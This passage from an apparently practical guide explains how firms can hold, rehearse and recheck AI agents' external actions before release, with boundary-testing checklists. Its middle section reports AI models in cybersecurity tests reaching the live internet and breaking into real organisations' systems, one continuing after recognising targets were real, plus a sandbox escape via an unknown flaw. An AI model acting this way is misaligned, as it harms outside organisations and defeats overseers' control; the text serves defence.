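An email that complies with every rule when the agent proposes it may violate one by the time it is sent. If the user revokes access while the email is in the queue, sending it would break the rule that nothing goes out after revocation. Hempel and colleagues state KAIROS's guarantees in terms of the order in which effects leave, because that can differ from the order in which the agent proposes them. The firm should therefore check each effect against its rules again at the moment of release.

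Queued transfers can exceed the daily cap in the same way as parallel ones, so the firm should reserve each transfer's amount against the cap when it enters the queue and release that amount if the manager refuses. The agent then learns immediately if another transfer would exceed the cap.

Someone else may also change the data a held action depends on. Mraz and colleagues propose conditional writes for this case. The agent sends its change with a description of what it has read, and the service applies the change only if that information is still current. For instance, a supplier database could accept a new payment date only if the account number is still the one the agent saw.

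Conflicts are harder to find when each change looks correct by itself. In an example from Mraz and colleagues, one agent removes a definition after finding that nothing uses it, while another adds code that relies on it. They edit different files, so their copies of the program merge without a reported conflict, but the combined program doesn't work.

The researchers observed related problems when several agents worked on a change to Django, a widely used web framework. Running the subtasks in parallel took about 40% less time than running them in sequence but produced errors. A revised plan that accounted for the missing dependencies succeeded and was 1.23 times as fast as the sequential version. These are averages of five runs on one task, so the exact speeds matter less than the kind of failure. A firm that lets agents work on separate copies should test the combined result before releasing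 it, even if every copy has passed its own tests.

### Rehearsing on a copy

A firm can also let the agent run the whole task on a copy of the real system first. If the agent has to remove duplicate customer records, the firm can check how many it deleted from the copy before anyone touches the original database. The firm would then notice if the agent had deleted 4,000 records instead of 40.

After a successful rehearsal, the firm should apply the recorded changes to the real database. If it runs the agent again instead, the language model may issue a different command, and the approval would then apply to work that nobody has checked. KAIROS avoids this by copying the staged changes into the real directory when it commits them.

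The copy can differ from the original in ways that matter. A simulated bank may accept an account number that the real bank would reject. The test database may lack the old records that would make a script fail, or the rule that automatically emails every customer whose record changes. A rehearsal is therefore better at revealing mistakes than at ruling them out. The firm should list the known differences and treat every effect that depends on one of them as untested.

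The agent must also be unable to reach the original from the copy. PocketOS's staging environment was separate in name, but the token its agent found also worked on the production database.

### A connection that should have been closed

KAIROS's guarantees assume that the monitored channels are the only ways out. A proof that relies on this assumption cannot show that it is true of a particular installation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes what happened when a similar assumption was false.

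Anthropic was testing its models' hacking skills on fictional targets, in environments supplied by a partner company, Irregular. Each model was told that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environments were connected to the internet, and neither company knew. In three incidents, models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

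In Anthropic's tests, the models didn't have to break through a boundary because there wasn't one. A stronger sandbox might have held OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face attack, where they escaped by exploiting an unknown software flaw, but it wouldn't have helped in Anthropic's case. A simple test of the connection from inside the environment might have revealed the problem before the first run. Anthropic lists careful checks of every internet route and live monitoring among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

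Anthropic found the incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 old test runs. The earliest of the three happened in April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything. The incidents involved six runs, but six in 141,006 isn't the rate at which models misuse an open connection, because many of the other runs may not have had one.

The first review also missed some runs that had internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, will investigate for an initial eight weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with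 early version of Claude*.

Telling the models that they were offline probably made matters worse, because it gave them a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. The three models in the first disclosure responded differently to signs that their targets were real. One recognised this and continued. Another suspected it but concluded it was still in a simulation. The newest stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Three incidents in different tests are too few to show that newer models are safer, and a firm shouldn't rely on an agent to notice that it has left the sandbox.

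The agent also has to be able to stop. In the fourth incident, the model tried to end the task eight times, but a configuration error prevented it, according to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*. The model then broke into a real system, and the session ended only when it reached its usage limit. CBS News also reports that Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had really been isolated.

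Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests for about a month and changed its controls. Business Today's *Anthropic resumes Claude testing after real world hacks* describes a new classifier that detects unexpected internet access and escape attempts, and can block an action and alert a person. Outside evaluators must now use sealed sandboxes, stress-test those sandboxes and monitor the models continuously.

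### Checks before relying on a hold

The first group of checks concerns the boundary:

- From inside the sandbox, try to reach a harmless server that the firm controls, by every route the agent could use, including scripts. Read the server's own log to find out what arrived.
- Search the sandbox for credentials, and test which outside systems each one opens.
- Repeat these tests after every change to the tools or the network. If a supplier runs the environment, agree in writing who tests each connection.
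- If an effect appears outside without a release, stop every run that uses the same set-up.
- Check that the agent can end its task at any time.

The holding time needs a separate decision for each kind of effect:

- Ask whether the agent needs the real reply. If it does, decide before the request leaves.
- Write down what evidence might arrive during the hold and when. If none can arrive in time, waiting only adds delay.
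- Set a deadline that falls before any reservation or approval expires.
- Refuse the effect if nobody has decided by the deadline, as Metere recommends for human approvals. First make sure that a refusal won't leave a job half done.
- Count how many held effects each task has to continue past, and how many tasks fail as a result.

The commit decision comes last:

- Check every rule again, using the effects that have happened by then.
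- Show the approver the actual changes and where the important values came from. "This account number comes from an email, not from the user" is more useful than "untrusted", which Hempel and colleagues found that a language model reads as a verdict.
- Release exactly what the approver saw. If anything changes, ask again.
- Afterwards, compare the outside records with the approvals. Under Metere's criterion, every effect must match one action that the log records as approved and executed, and every such action must match one effect. A payment on the bank statement with no entry in the log means that the agent has another way out.
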